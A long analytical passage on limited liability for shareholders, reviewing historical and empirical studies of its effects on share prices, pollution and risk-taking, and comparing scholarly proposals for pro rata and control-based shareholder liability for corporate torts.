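American Express had thousands of shareholders without limited liability, which refutes the claim that such a company must have it. It is weaker evidence about dangerous industries, because a business selling travellers' cheques and credit cards was unlikely to injure large numbers of people. Its shareholders did face one serious threat, when claimants sued the company for more than twice its net assets over a 1963 fraud involving soybean oil whose quantities it had certified. Carney doubts that shareholders could have foreseen this, so earlier share prices may not show what investors would have paid if they had taken the risk seriously.

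### California's change of rule

California should provide a better test, because it changed its liability rule while its companies' shares were trading in New York. Weinstein collected monthly returns from 1926 to 1935 for every identifiable California corporation on the New York Stock Exchange, and for similar companies incorporated elsewhere. If shareholders valued limited liability, California shares should have done unusually well in the months when the change became more likely.

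Weinstein found little effect on share values and, at best, weak evidence that the change affected the number of new companies. Weinstein's later article, *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (2005), again describes the effect on shareholders' wealth as undetectable.

Limited liability can be valuable to shareholders even if its effect on share prices is too small to detect. Suppose a company worth $10 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of failing with $10 million of debts that its shareholders would have to pay. This would cost them $10,000 a year on average. For investors who want a 5% return, avoiding that cost forever is worth about $200,000, so limited liability should raise the share price by 2%. But if the shares of twenty such companies each moved by 15% in a typical month for unrelated reasons, their average would still move by more than 3%, which could easily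 hide the gain.

The effect was even harder to see because investors learned of the change in stages, and the stock market crashed partway through. In November 1928 voters allowed the legislature to change the rule for companies with "Limited" or "Ltd." in their names. From August 1929 a company could get limited liability by adding either word to its name, and two years later the new corporate code extended it to companies generally.

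Companies could also choose where to incorporate. Those that most disliked California's rule may have gone elsewhere, leaving behind the ones that cared least. Weinstein recognizes this problem but thinks it was limited, since local banks and utilities had little choice. Incorporating elsewhere also gave little protection, because California applied its rule to other states' companies for debts from business they did in California, and the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld this by 1914. Some companies in the comparison group may therefore have benefited from the change too, which would understate the gain to California's own companies.

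The old rule was also milder than it sounds. A creditor could agree by contract not to pursue shareholders, and shareholders' liability for a debt ended three years after the company took it on. Lawsuits on behalf of large groups of injured people were almost unknown. Weinstein searched a legal database for such a suit against a California corporation between 1900 and 1928 and found none. The study is therefore weak evidence of what investors would pay to avoid liability for a modern disaster.

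Some evidence suggests that the change made California shares easier to trade. Koskinen and colleagues report that Bargeron and Lehn (2017) found a significant rise in trading volume and turnover, compared with companies outside California. This supports the theory that limited liability makes shares more transferable. It is also compatible with Weinstein's result, because easier trading might raise share prices too little to be distinguished from other market movements.

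### Canadian income trusts

The strongest evidence that limited liability helps companies raise money comes from Canadian income trusts in the early 2000s. These were listed businesses that owned operating companies and paid out most of their cash to investors, largely to save tax. They ran oil fields, restaurants and factories much as corporations did, but in most provinces their investors lacked the statutory protection from the business's debts that corporate shareholders had.

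Ordinary savers bought into the trusts anyway. By the end of November 2004, the average Ontario trust was worth C$297 million, although Ontario had not yet limited trust investors' liability. Many pension funds and other institutions avoided the trusts. Canada's main share index also excluded them until mid-2005 because of concern about liability.

Between 2004 and 2006, five provinces passed laws protecting trust investors. Koskinen and colleagues compared about 70 trusts with about 250 corporations, which already had limited liability, before and after these laws. In the three days around the news of Alberta's law, Alberta's trusts gained 1.11% more than the market would predict, while its corporations and Ontario's trusts showed no significant gain. When Ontario acted in December 2004, its trusts gained 2.23%, or about C$6.6 million for an average trust.

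After the laws took effect, institutions bought more of the trusts, and the trusts raised more outside finance and invested more. Energy trusts, for example, issued more shares and spent more on equipment, and their profits rose. Oil prices were rising at the same time, but the study compared energy trusts with energy corporations facing the same prices. This design is much better than comparing Massachusetts with New York, because the provinces changed the law for existing businesses and left similar ones unaffected.

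Alberta's trusts gained another 2.14% when Ontario passed its law, even though their own investors had been protected since July. Ontario's law may have raised their price by making trusts more likely to enter the share index, which would bring in new buyers. If so, part of the measured benefit came from satisfying index providers and institutions rather than from the protection itself. Concern about liability was still the original obstacle, but its effect depended on how those organizations responded to it.

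Canadian legal scholars had thought investors were very unlikely ever to have to pay, and there were no recorded major lawsuits against listed trusts. Koskinen and colleagues infer that limited liability would be worth even more where the risk was serious. That is plausible, but institutions may have been reacting to an unclear legal position. A rule that set out exactly what investors might owe could frighten them less than a remote but undefined threat.

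The study is less informative about growth in the whole economy. A pension fund that disliked the liability that came with the trusts could buy shares in a Canadian corporation, which already had limited liability, so some of the money the trusts attracted after the change may have come from corporations. The results show that lacking limited liability is a disadvantage when competitors have it, but not how much less people would invest if no company had it.

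### What removing it might do today

Since 1937, Brazilian law has partly removed limited liability for one group of creditors by making a parent company jointly and severally liable for what its subsidiaries owe their workers. Pargendler and Pasqualeto's *Overcoming Corporate Separateness* (2026) found that legislators were mainly worried about foreign groups using separate companies to avoid Brazilian labour law. A 2017 reform was meant to reduce workers' protections but widened this one.

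Courts enforce the rule. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court applied the same idea outside labour law when it froze the assets of Starlink's Brazilian subsidiaries because X, the social media company, had disobeyed its orders. Elon Musk controlled both businesses, but they had different shareholders.

Foreign groups still operate in Brazil after almost ninety years of this rule, so the rule cannot have made investment there impossible. It may have reduced investment, but Pargendler and Pasqualeto do not measure whether it did. They also point out that developing countries are likely to have weaker procedures for enforcing workers' claims, which would make such a rule less costly for companies than it looks.

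The 1937 statute made parent companies pay, not their individual shareholders, so it did not threaten the diversification that the modern defence of limited liability relies on. Wages are also fairly predictable, so a group can budget for them in a way it cannot for an industrial disaster. Brazil's experience is therefore more useful for judging liability within corporate groups than for judging whether every shareholder should pay.

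*Deprogramming Corporations* (Pargendler, 2026) notes that New York has long held a corporation's ten largest shareholders liable for unpaid wages, and in 2016 extended this rule to corporations formed elsewhere. The rule exempts companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange, so New York's role as a financial centre does not show that public markets can function under it.

The historical cases are also an uncertain guide to the present. Investors in a nineteenth-century bank worried mainly about deposits and loans, whereas shareholders in a modern chemical company might have to pay for injuries to thousands of strangers. Investors might tolerate the first risk but not the second. But modern investors can diversify and insure more easily, and most proposals that scholars now take seriously would use pro rata liability, which is less frightening than the joint and several liability that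 British bank shareholders accepted.

A fall in share prices after removing limited liability would not by itself show that society was worse off. Suppose a company worth $1 billion does an average of $5 million of harm a year that it will never pay for. If its shareholders had to pay for that harm and wanted a 5% return, their shares would lose about $100 million in value, but the people at risk would gain roughly the same amount in compensation, less the cost of collecting it. Similarly, some of the gains in Canada may have come at the expense of people who would have gone unpaid after an accident, since the effects were strongest for energy trusts, which were also more exposed to environmental accidents.

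Share prices would also fall if investors stopped funding worthwhile projects, which would be a loss to society. Studies of share prices and trading cannot distinguish that loss from a transfer to the people at risk.

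## Whether it makes firms take too much risk with other people

Limited liability can leave injured people unpaid, but critics think it also causes some of the injuries. If owners will never have to pay for the worst accidents, they have less reason to prevent them. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this happens, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the effect. There is good evidence that companies pollute more when someone else will pay for the clean-up, but much less evidence about rare disasters that cost many times what a company owns.

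### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. The same is true of a company's owners. Suppose a company has assets A and a probability p of doing harm H. Society's expected loss (the average over many such gambles) is p × H, but the owners' is p times A or H, whichever is smaller.

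For example, a company with $1 billion in assets is considering a project that would earn $100 million, which it would pay out to its owners. The project has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so the project costs society $400 million on average. But the owners can lose only the company's $1 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million, and they gain $90 million on average by going ahead.

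The owners also have little reason to make the project safer. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm but reduce the owners' expected loss by only $5 million. They have even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A containment system that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion, without making an accident less likely, would be worth $450 million to society but nothing to the owners, who would lose $1 billion in an accident either way.

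Defenders of limited liability reply that companies have their own reasons to insure, but in Shavell's model those reasons weaken as the possible harm grows. Full cover for this project would cost at least $500 million, and 98% of that would pay for losses the owners would never bear. In the model, owners who care only about average returns buy no insurance, and risk-averse owners buy it only if their assets are large enough compared with the harm.

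The problem is smaller when courts apply a negligence standard instead of strict liability, because a careful company then owes nothing. Suppose the law requires the $50 million precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the chance that the company loses its assets, so it is worthwhile only for a company with more than $10 billion. Under negligence, it removes the risk of liability, so it is worthwhile for any company with more than $5 billion. The company in the example would skip the precaution under either rule. A negligence standard also doesn't stop a careful company, however rich, from running a project that does more harm than good.

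Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (*Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, 2009) note that this is unrealistic for firms. A firm that pays for precautions out of assets it would lose in an accident anyway is partly spending its victims' money, so it might even spend too much on them. With a 1% risk of an accident, however, this makes almost no difference.

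Even without limited liability, a person can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they owe. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, considers an investment with a 90% chance of earning $500 million and a 10% chance of losing $4.5 billion, which on average gains society nothing. An investor with $900 million and no limited liability would still gain $360 million on average, because they can't lose more than they have. Running the business through a company with only $100 million in it raises the average gain to $440 million. In this example, limited liability adds $80 million to an incentive that was already large.

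Limited liability probably matters more because it lets investors diversify. An investor afraid of losing everything might refuse a gamble even if it would make money on average. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of similar companies doesn't have that fear and would want all of them to take the gamble. Diversification therefore makes investors willing to fund harmful projects as well as the worthwhile ones that defenders of limited liability have in mind.

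### How debt, dividends and subsidiaries widen the gap

Owners can reduce what they stand to lose without reducing the danger to others, for example by having the company borrow. If $800 million of the company's $1 billion comes from a bank with security over its property, the owners have only $200 million at risk, and victims can collect only what is left after the bank takes what it is owed.

Schley argues that lenders restrain companies because they want their money back. Simkovic is less convinced, because a lender who would lose everything in a $2 billion accident has no further reason to worry about a $50 billion one, and because lenders often accept looser restrictions in return for higher interest. A 2008 American court ruling made the creditors of some companies bear the cost of cleaning up certain pollutants. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022)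 found that, after the ruling, loans became more expensive and companies close to bankruptcy released less of those pollutants. This suggests that lenders can restrain a company when they have more to lose.

Owners can also take the profits out. If the company in the example earns $100 million a year for ten years and pays it all in dividends, the owners have recovered their whole investment, and victims of a later accident can still collect only $1 billion. Simkovic calls this a "one-way valve". Courts rarely make shareholders return dividends paid while the company was solvent.

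A company can close before anyone discovers the harm it caused. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that shareholders usually remain liable for three to five years after a company dissolves, up to the amount they received from it. If a disease took twenty years to appear, its victims would be too late to claim against those shareholders.

The third method is to put the dangerous activity in a subsidiary. The parent company can then lose only what it has invested in the subsidiary. The table shows how each method applies to the project with a 1% chance of $50 billion in harm.

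| Arrangement | Most the owners can lose | Owners' expected loss | What halving the risk saves them | Victims collect, of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners pay for all the harm | $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $50 billion |
| Company has kept ten years of profits | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Company has paid out its profits | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $1 billion |
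| Same company with an $800 million secured loan | $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | $200 million |
| Project in a subsidiary with $50 million | $50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50 million |

Some companies have openly used these methods. Hansmann and Kraakman report that Philip Morris created its holding company partly to protect each business from the others' liabilities. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Shell announced that it would use independent contractors to transport crude oil.

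But Shell's plan does not seem to have been typical. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that oil companies contracted out less after the spill increased their potential liability. The paper's explanation is that a contractor with few assets has little reason to be careful, and its accidents may cost the oil company more than the arrangement saves. That makes sense where courts can still hold the oil company responsible, but it is less reassuring where a separate company blocks the claim.

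### Small firms in hazardous industries

If companies isolate dangerous work to avoid liability, small firms should become more common in hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested this with data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures were changing liability law. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which harm people many years after exposure, so a company has time to move its assets. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, small firms multiplied faster in the more hazardous industries than general industrial trends would predict.

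Hansmann and Kraakman treat this as strong evidence that a very large proportion of the new firms existed mainly to avoid liability. That conclusion is too strong, because a pattern of entry does not show why the firms entered. The study also did not report how many of the firms were independent rather than subsidiaries, and an independent firm might have entered because it could do the work more cheaply.

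*Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied pollution by comparing American states that made polluters strictly liable at different times. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because liability affected them less, but their number did not necessarily grow. Liability therefore seems to make companies more careful, though it works less well on those with little to lose.

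### Pollution after parent companies gained protection

The best direct study of limited liability uses a change in American environmental law. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners or operators of a toxic site have to pay to clean it up. Clean-up costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's site. In seven of the court system's regions, a parent could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary, or in some of them merely because it had the power to do so. Elsewhere the government had to pierce the corporate veil to hold the parent liable.

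The Supreme Court settled the question in 1998. It held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company was liable only if it had operated the polluting facility itself or the government could pierce the corporate veil. The ruling gave parent companies protection in the seven regions and changed little in the others.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so the results should not simply reflect one region having dirtier companies or industries.

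In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. They also became 15 to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, so the extra pollution did not come from making more goods. The companies seem to have spent less on preventing pollution.

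The details fit Shavell's model well. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, the ones whose parents would have faced a bill under the old rule. Shares in the parents with the most to gain also rose about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing. Weinstein found no clear gain when California adopted limited liability, perhaps because investors there had seen little risk.

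The study has some limits. Companies report their own emissions, although government audits found that the figures were usually close. The data measure pounds of chemicals, not injuries. The ruling narrowed only one route to liability, and other rules still governed waste at working plants, so the effect of removing all liability could be considerably larger than 5 to 9%. The study also looks at parent companies, which can order a subsidiary to buy better equipment, unlike someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund.

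A study of chemical companies, described in Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, found a much larger number. Each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the *Bestfoods* comparison, because companies with dirtier operations may have more layers for other reasons.

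### Oil and gas wells

Texas made the opposite change in 2001, when it required oil and gas producers to have private insurance for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to producers with few assets or a bad record. If small producers had been careless because they could avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt, the rule should have affected them more than large producers, which could already pay.

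*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found this pattern in state records. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially, and they produced less. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small producers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the change, while large producers behaved much as before. The small firms with the worst records left the business, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production.

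Some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks that production may have done more harm than good. But insurance also has administrative costs, so the rule may have driven out some firms that were worth keeping.

This is strong evidence that firms take more risk when they cannot pay for the damage. It is less clear how much of that extra risk was due to limited liability. The owner of a tiny drilling company may not have much personal wealth either, so making the owner liable might have changed much less than requiring the company to buy insurance.

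The rule also did not end the problem. In 2025, The Texas Tribune reported that nearly 8,900 of the state's inactive wells had no owner because the companies responsible were bankrupt or no longer existed. An unsealed well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater, and sealing one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

Large companies can avoid this cost by selling their old wells to small ones. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which acquired several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier. It arrived in the oil fields in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

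*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines how common this is, using records of hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the less valuable ones change hands more often, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later if a company had sold them. The difference was larger when the buyer was small.

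Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with lower costs can keep an old well going after a large one would have given up, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. That doesn't explain why buyers leave more of their dead wells unsealed, but they may have picked wells that were unusually expensive to seal, so avoiding liability may not account for the whole difference.

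### Banks under double liability and partnership

Before the 1930s, many shareholders in American banks had double liability. Esty (1998) and Grossman (2001) found that banks took less risk when their shareholders had more to lose. But Grossman found that this difference disappeared during widespread financial distress, when depositors most needed protection.

The threat was real, but creditors recovered about half of what shareholders owed, often after long and expensive efforts, according to research that Simkovic cites. States also chose their own liability rules, so those with stricter rules may have had cautious bankers for other reasons.

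Even if double liability made bankers more careful, it would do little about much larger harms. If the owners in the earlier example had paid in $1 billion, double liability would raise their expected loss from $10 million to at most $20 million, while the expected harm is $500 million. The rule suits bank failures better because a failed bank usually has enough assets to cover much of what it owes.

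Harris points to investment banks as a more recent case. Until 1970 the New York Stock Exchange required them to be partnerships, whose partners could be personally liable for the firm's debts. They then became public corporations in several waves, ending with Goldman Sachs in 1999. By 2007, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers each had more than $30 of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money. A fall of about 3% in the value of a bank's assets would then wipe out its shareholders' money.

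Harris suggests that limiting the partners' liability may have led banks to borrow more and take more risk, but does not claim that this alone caused the financial crisis. The case is suggestive at best, because almost four decades passed between the first conversions and the crisis, and there is no group of similar banks that remained partnerships to compare them with. Going public also meant that bankers risked outside investors' money as well as their own, which could encourage borrowing under any liability rule.

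### Why companies may be more careful or less careful than the model predicts

Managers do not always want to take the risks that diversified shareholders would like them to take. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies that faced new liability because their workers had handled chemicals later identified as carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with relatively high operating cash flows rather than gamble. Shareholders disliked the purchases, which managers seem to have made to protect themselves. A company that grows this way has more assets to pay its victims with, unless it keeps the new business in a separate subsidiary.

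This restraint depends on how companies pay their managers. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded them for volatility, as stock options do. Reformers usually recommend tying managers' pay to the share price so that managers serve shareholders. Simkovic argues more generally that this also gives managers the shareholders' reasons to put costs on strangers.

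Companies also harm people when they could easily afford to pay for the damage. DuPont's pollution eventually cost it around $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from the resulting trials to work out why the company polluted. They concluded that polluting had been rational for DuPont, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health, because it was unlikely to be caught. Making its shareholders personally liable would not have changed that calculation.

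Limited liability is therefore only one possible cause of carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists being judgment-proof alongside competition, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout, and applies the list to frontier AI developers.

### Where the $4.3 trillion estimate comes from

LoPucki writes that Simkovic "conservatively estimated" that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to others in 2017, equal to about a fifth of the American economy. Simkovic did not calculate the number from 2017 data, and it does not measure the effect of limited liability, which would be hard to defend if it were responsible for even half that amount.

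Ralph Estes, an accountant, tried in the 1990s to add up all the costs that American businesses impose on other people. He combined original research with existing estimates and reached $2.618 trillion for 1994. Simkovic adjusted this only for inflation, which gives $4.3 trillion in 2017 dollars. The adjustment does not account for economic growth since 1994 or for any change in how dangerous businesses are.

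The largest item, $1.2 trillion in 1994 dollars, is for price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising. Simkovic concedes that including monopoly prices may stretch the idea of shifting costs to outsiders. Without this item, the total would be about $2.3 trillion in 2017 dollars. Other large items include $275 billion for deaths from workplace cancer and $226 billion for the health effects of air pollution. Estes also counted all businesses, including partnerships and sole traders without limited liability.

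Simkovic gives a narrower tally from 1999, covering only cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace accidents and workplace cancer. It comes to about $900 billion in 2017 dollars, or 4 to 5% of the economy. Its figure for workplace cancer, $274.7 billion, is identical to the one in Estes's total for 1994, so the tally is not an independent check on that total.

Both tallies measure harm that the responsible business did not pay for, whatever the reason. Often the reason has nothing to do with limited liability. The pollution may have been legal, or nobody could prove which company caused a particular cancer, or the victims never sued. Simkovic answers that limited liability matters even when no company goes bankrupt, because victims and regulators settle for less under the threat of insolvency. He is right, but nobody has estimated how much of the total this explains, and it could be a small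 fraction.

But the estimates leave out risks that companies took without causing an accident. The project in the earlier example has a 99% chance of adding nothing to a tally like Estes's, even though on average it costs society $400 million more than it earns.

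## Proposals to make shareholders or controllers pay

If companies take too many risks because their owners never pay for the worst accidents, one remedy is to make the owners pay. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to do this since 1991. The main difficulty is collecting the money, because some designs spread the debt over thousands of shareholders and others place it on a few people who may not have enough.

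### Pro rata liability for injuries

Hansmann and Kraakman would make all shareholders owe part of the tort damages a company cannot pay, in proportion to their shares. The rule would apply to individuals, funds and parent corporations. Banks, suppliers and other contract creditors would still have no claim on shareholders who had not agreed to one. If a mutual fund could not pay its part, the fund's own investors would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings.

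They would also change the order of payment in bankruptcy, so that contract creditors were paid before tort victims unless the company and its lenders agreed otherwise. The failed company described earlier has $10 million and owes $6 million to a bank, $4 million to suppliers and $36 million to people it has injured. Today the victims get $3.6 million. Under the proposal, the bank and the suppliers would take the whole $10 million, and the victims would claim $36 million from the shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman say this protects both groups better than current law, but the victims would be worse off than they are now if they collected less than a tenth of what the shareholders owed them.

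Because shares change hands constantly, the law also needs a date for deciding which shareholders must pay. The date of the injury works badly for something like asbestos, which harmed people gradually over ten or twenty years, because courts would have to divide the debt among everyone who held shares in that time. The date of the judgment is simple, but shareholders could sell to people with no money as soon as the case started to go badly. Hansmann and Kraakman choose the date of the earliest of three events: the victims file their claims, the managers learn that claims are highly probable, or the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its debts.

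Suppose a chemical tank bursts on 1 March, the managers realize on 3 March that ruinous claims are coming, and the first victim sues on 20 March. Under the proposal, whoever held shares on 3 March owes part of the unpaid damages, even after selling them on 10 March. The buyer owes nothing for this accident, so trading can continue. But the new shareholders would have little reason to preserve the company's assets for the victims, since the old shareholders would owe any shortfall. The proposal therefore gives managers a duty to protect the old shareholders, for example by buying insurance after the accident, as happened after a fire at an MGM hotel.

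A drawback of this date is that people who held shares while a company did something dangerous, and sold before anyone suspected it, would owe nothing. The rule would affect them only if buyers already worried about the danger and paid less for the shares.

### Whether the shares would move out of reach

Pro rata liability would make shares in dangerous companies more attractive to people with little that creditors could take. Hansmann and Kraakman call them "high rollers" and quote a 1990 newspaper report about one. Kyle McAlister, a Texas oil trader, offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, so that he would be liable for any spill. He wanted at least 20 cents a barrel, or $200,000 for a cargo of a million barrels, and planned to move to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts.

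Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are many suitable high rollers. Someone who wants to own a chemical plant this way must have enough money to persuade lenders to finance it, but little more, and must be willing to risk bankruptcy and able to run the plant competently. Oil tankers are easier to own this way because they make good collateral for a loan, so Hansmann and Kraakman would add compulsory insurance for them.

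Grundfest (1992) argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that investors could defeat the rule on a much larger scale through the stock market. Those beyond the courts' reach would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and others would buy safer ones. Both groups could then use financial contracts to get roughly the returns they would have had without the rule. The rule would change who held the shares without making the companies more careful.

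A company could make this easier by replacing most of its shares with convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. A bank could also set up a fund that held only the dangerous company's shares and raised its money by selling debt and options. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, reply that courts could treat such investments as shares when their purpose was to avoid liability. They add that replacing even 90% of a large company's shares might save it nothing, because the thousands of remaining shareholders could still have enough money to cover the damages. A company that went much further would be conspicuous. This is a good answer to deliberate schemes, and courts stopped similar ones when American bank shareholders had double liability.

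Foreign shareholders would be harder to collect from, because their home courts might refuse to enforce the debt. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested requiring that at least 60% of the shareholders in risky industries be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or residents of countries that had agreed by treaty to cooperate. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Grundfest objected that foreigners could set up an American fund to hold the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted this and said they would count such a fund as American only to the extent that its owners were American.

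They admit that they chose 60% arbitrarily. Regulators would also have to decide which industries counted as risky and track who was behind each fund. The proposal could probably work, but it would need a system of ownership controls, which makes it more complicated than a simple pro rata rule sounds.

### Suing thousands of shareholders

In 1992, the legal scholar Janet Cooper Alexander argued that an American state could not adopt pro rata liability on its own. *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) illustrates the dispute with a hypothetical disaster. Gas from a plant in Illinois does $10 billion of damage. The subsidiary that owns the plant has $20 million, and its parent has $5 billion. Both are Delaware corporations. Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, but Delaware law protects shareholders, including parent companies.

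If Illinois law applies, the victims can take the parent's $5 billion and claim nearly $5 billion more from its shareholders. A Massachusetts investor with $50,000 of shares loses them and owes almost another $50,000. Hansmann and Kraakman read Alexander as arguing that Delaware law applies instead, so the victims get only the subsidiary's $20 million. Alexander also thought that Illinois courts would have no power over the Massachusetts investor even if Illinois law did apply.

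Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, such as voting, but need not govern what it owes to strangers. They rely partly on the decisions that let California apply its pro rata rule to other states' companies, including one whose charter excluded personal liability. They concede that the law is unsettled. Both sides prefer a federal statute, and Alexander described one that she thought would be constitutional, so her objection applies mainly to states acting alone.

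A federal statute would not remove the cost of collecting from shareholders. Carney points out that pro rata liability moves this cost from wealthy investors to the injured. In the Illinois example, someone with $1,000 of shares would owe slightly less than $1,000, which is probably too little to be worth a lawsuit.

Hansmann and Kraakman would have one court handle all the claims and charge the cost of collection to shareholders who contested their bills and lost. They note that bankruptcy trustees already collect from thousands of a failed company's debtors, and could sell the small debts to collection agencies. Institutions owned about 45% of American shares in 1990, so much of the money would come from a limited number of large investors. Victims would not need to collect from every shareholder for the rule to affect share prices. But victims would have to pay most of the legal costs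 before recovering any of those costs.

### Making those in control owe everything

In *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Mendelson (2002) proposes a rule that would avoid most of this cost by exempting small shareholders. Only shareholders whose ownership gave them the "capacity to control" the company when the harm occurred would be liable. They would owe all of the unpaid damages, jointly and severally if there were more than one. The rule would cover torts and similar violations of statutes.

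A majority shareholder would always qualify, even one who took no part in the business. For smaller stakes, courts would look at the facts. Mendelson mentions that American legal authorities tend to presume a shareholder has control at 25% or 20%, though officials have occasionally argued for 10%. A pension fund with 8% whose vote decided the election of one director would not qualify. Nor would a chief executive who held a few shares as part of a pay package.

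Mendelson's main example is Dow Corning, which Dow Chemical and Corning each half owned. Its board consisted entirely of people who were or had been officers and directors of the two parents. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 while facing thousands of claims over silicone breast implants, and courts refused to pierce the veil. Under Mendelson's rule, both parents would have owed whatever it could not pay. (In reality they contributed to a settlement, in return for protection from further lawsuits.)

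She argues that pro rata liability would leave controlling owners with too little to lose, because control often brings benefits that other shareholders do not get. Suppose a project would earn $100 million, and an owner with 51% of the shares would receive $70 million of it, partly because the owner buys the company's products cheaply. On average, the project would do $120 million of harm that the company could not pay for. Under pro rata liability, the owner would owe about $61 million of that, so it would go ahead even though the project does more harm than good. If the owner were liable for the full $120 million, it would refuse.

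But full liability can also stop worthwhile projects. If the average harm were $80 million, the project would be worth $20 million to society, but the owner would refuse because it would owe $80 million and gain only $70 million. Insurance would usually solve this, since the company would pay the premium, spreading the cost among all its shareholders. Mendelson concedes that her rule could deter useful activities that no insurer will cover.

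Hansmann and Kraakman argued in 1991 that any partial rule like this would be easy to avoid. If only wholly owned subsidiaries lost limited liability, parents would sell 5% of the shares to the public. If the threshold were 50%, they would keep 49% and remain in control. Mendelson's flexible test deals with the simplest of these ways of avoiding the rule, but litigation over who has control would cost more than applying a fixed percentage.

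### Control without shares

LoPucki proposes a federal statute that would base liability on actual control of a company instead of the capacity to control it. A shareholder who could control a company but stayed out of its affairs might therefore be liable under Mendelson's rule but not under LoPucki's. LoPucki's statute would also cover people who control a company without owning shares in it.

LoPucki also determines control as of the time of the wrongful act, not the harm. If a company makes a defective valve under one owner and the valve bursts under the next, the first owner would be liable. This is fairer to buyers and makes it harder for owners to escape liability by selling a dangerous business before an accident, but it could require courts to work out who controlled the company decades earlier.

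To deal with foreign owners, LoPucki would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. Controllers who did not pay what the courts ordered would lose access to the American market, and the United States would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them.

Exclusion is a strong threat to someone with a large and profitable American business, but a much weaker one when the debt exceeds the value of that business. A controller who owed $40 billion and whose remaining American business was worth $1 billion would lose less by leaving than by paying. The requirement could still keep out some owners who never intended to pay.

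### Four kinds of company

Suppose a company worth $10 billion causes $50 billion of harm and pays out everything it has, leaving $40 billion unpaid. The amount victims could collect of that $40 billion depends heavily on who owns and controls the company.

A company's founder might hold 15% of the shares but most of the votes, and have $2 billion of other wealth. If a disaster left $40 billion of damages unpaid, the founder would owe $6 billion under pro rata liability and the other shareholders would owe $34 billion. Under controller liability, the founder would owe the full $40 billion. The founder would lose the $2 billion under either rule, but victims could collect up to $36 billion under pro rata liability and only $2 billion under controller liability. Controller liability does give the founder more reason to prevent smaller disasters. If only $5 billion were unpaid, the founder would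 owe $750 million under pro rata liability but would lose the whole $2 billion under controller liability.

Under Mendelson's rule, shareholders owe nothing if ownership is dispersed and nobody has the capacity to control the company. She expects the managers of such companies to be more cautious because no large shareholder presses them to take risks. That is plausible, but stock options can also encourage managers to take risks. LoPucki's rule might apply to a chief executive who actually controlled the company, though few executives could pay a noticeable part of $40 billion. For these companies, only pro rata liability gives victims a claim on much of the shareholders' money.

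A nonprofit might control the company through a right to appoint its board. LoPucki's rule would then apply, but Mendelson's might not, because it requires control through ownership. But the nonprofit may have few assets apart from shares in the failed company, and it has no shareholders of its own for victims to pursue. A court could treat the nonprofit's directors as the controllers, though people who had no share in the profits might then owe billions. Pro rata liability would work better if outside investors held most of the shares.

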